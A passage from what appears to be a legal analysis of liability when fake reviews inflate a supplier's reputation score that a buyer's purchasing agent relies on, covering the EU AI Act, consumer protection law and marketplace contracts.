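None of the four texts required the reputation service to look for the fraud, although it was best placed to detect it. The service could check when the reviewers had registered and whether they had rated anyone else, and it might have been able to trace their money to a common source, as Xiong and colleagues did.

AI law may not apply to the service. If it calculates scores with a fixed formula, as the Beta method does, it is probably not an AI system under the EU AI Act. It also might not have an operator, since anyone can read ratings from a public blockchain and calculate a score. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents' reports are pooled, "no operator is responsible for the integrity of the resulting score".

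A person furnishing their own kitchen would have somewhat more protection than a professional buyer. The fake endorsements could breach EU consumer law, and in the UK a business that published them as consumer reviews would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent fakes. Professional buyers have less protection, presumably because lawmakers expect companies to investigate their suppliers. That expectation is harder to justify when a company has delegated the investigation to an agent that relies on the same false score.

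The furniture maker could get better protection by contract, through a private marketplace that verifies who owns each supplier, tests its own ratings with fake accounts and refunds buyers who lose money because of a false score. The marketplace's terms would make a named party responsible for the problem, which is what "assigned" means for laws, but they would cover only members. The furniture maker would have fewer suppliers to choose from and would probably pay more for its hinges.
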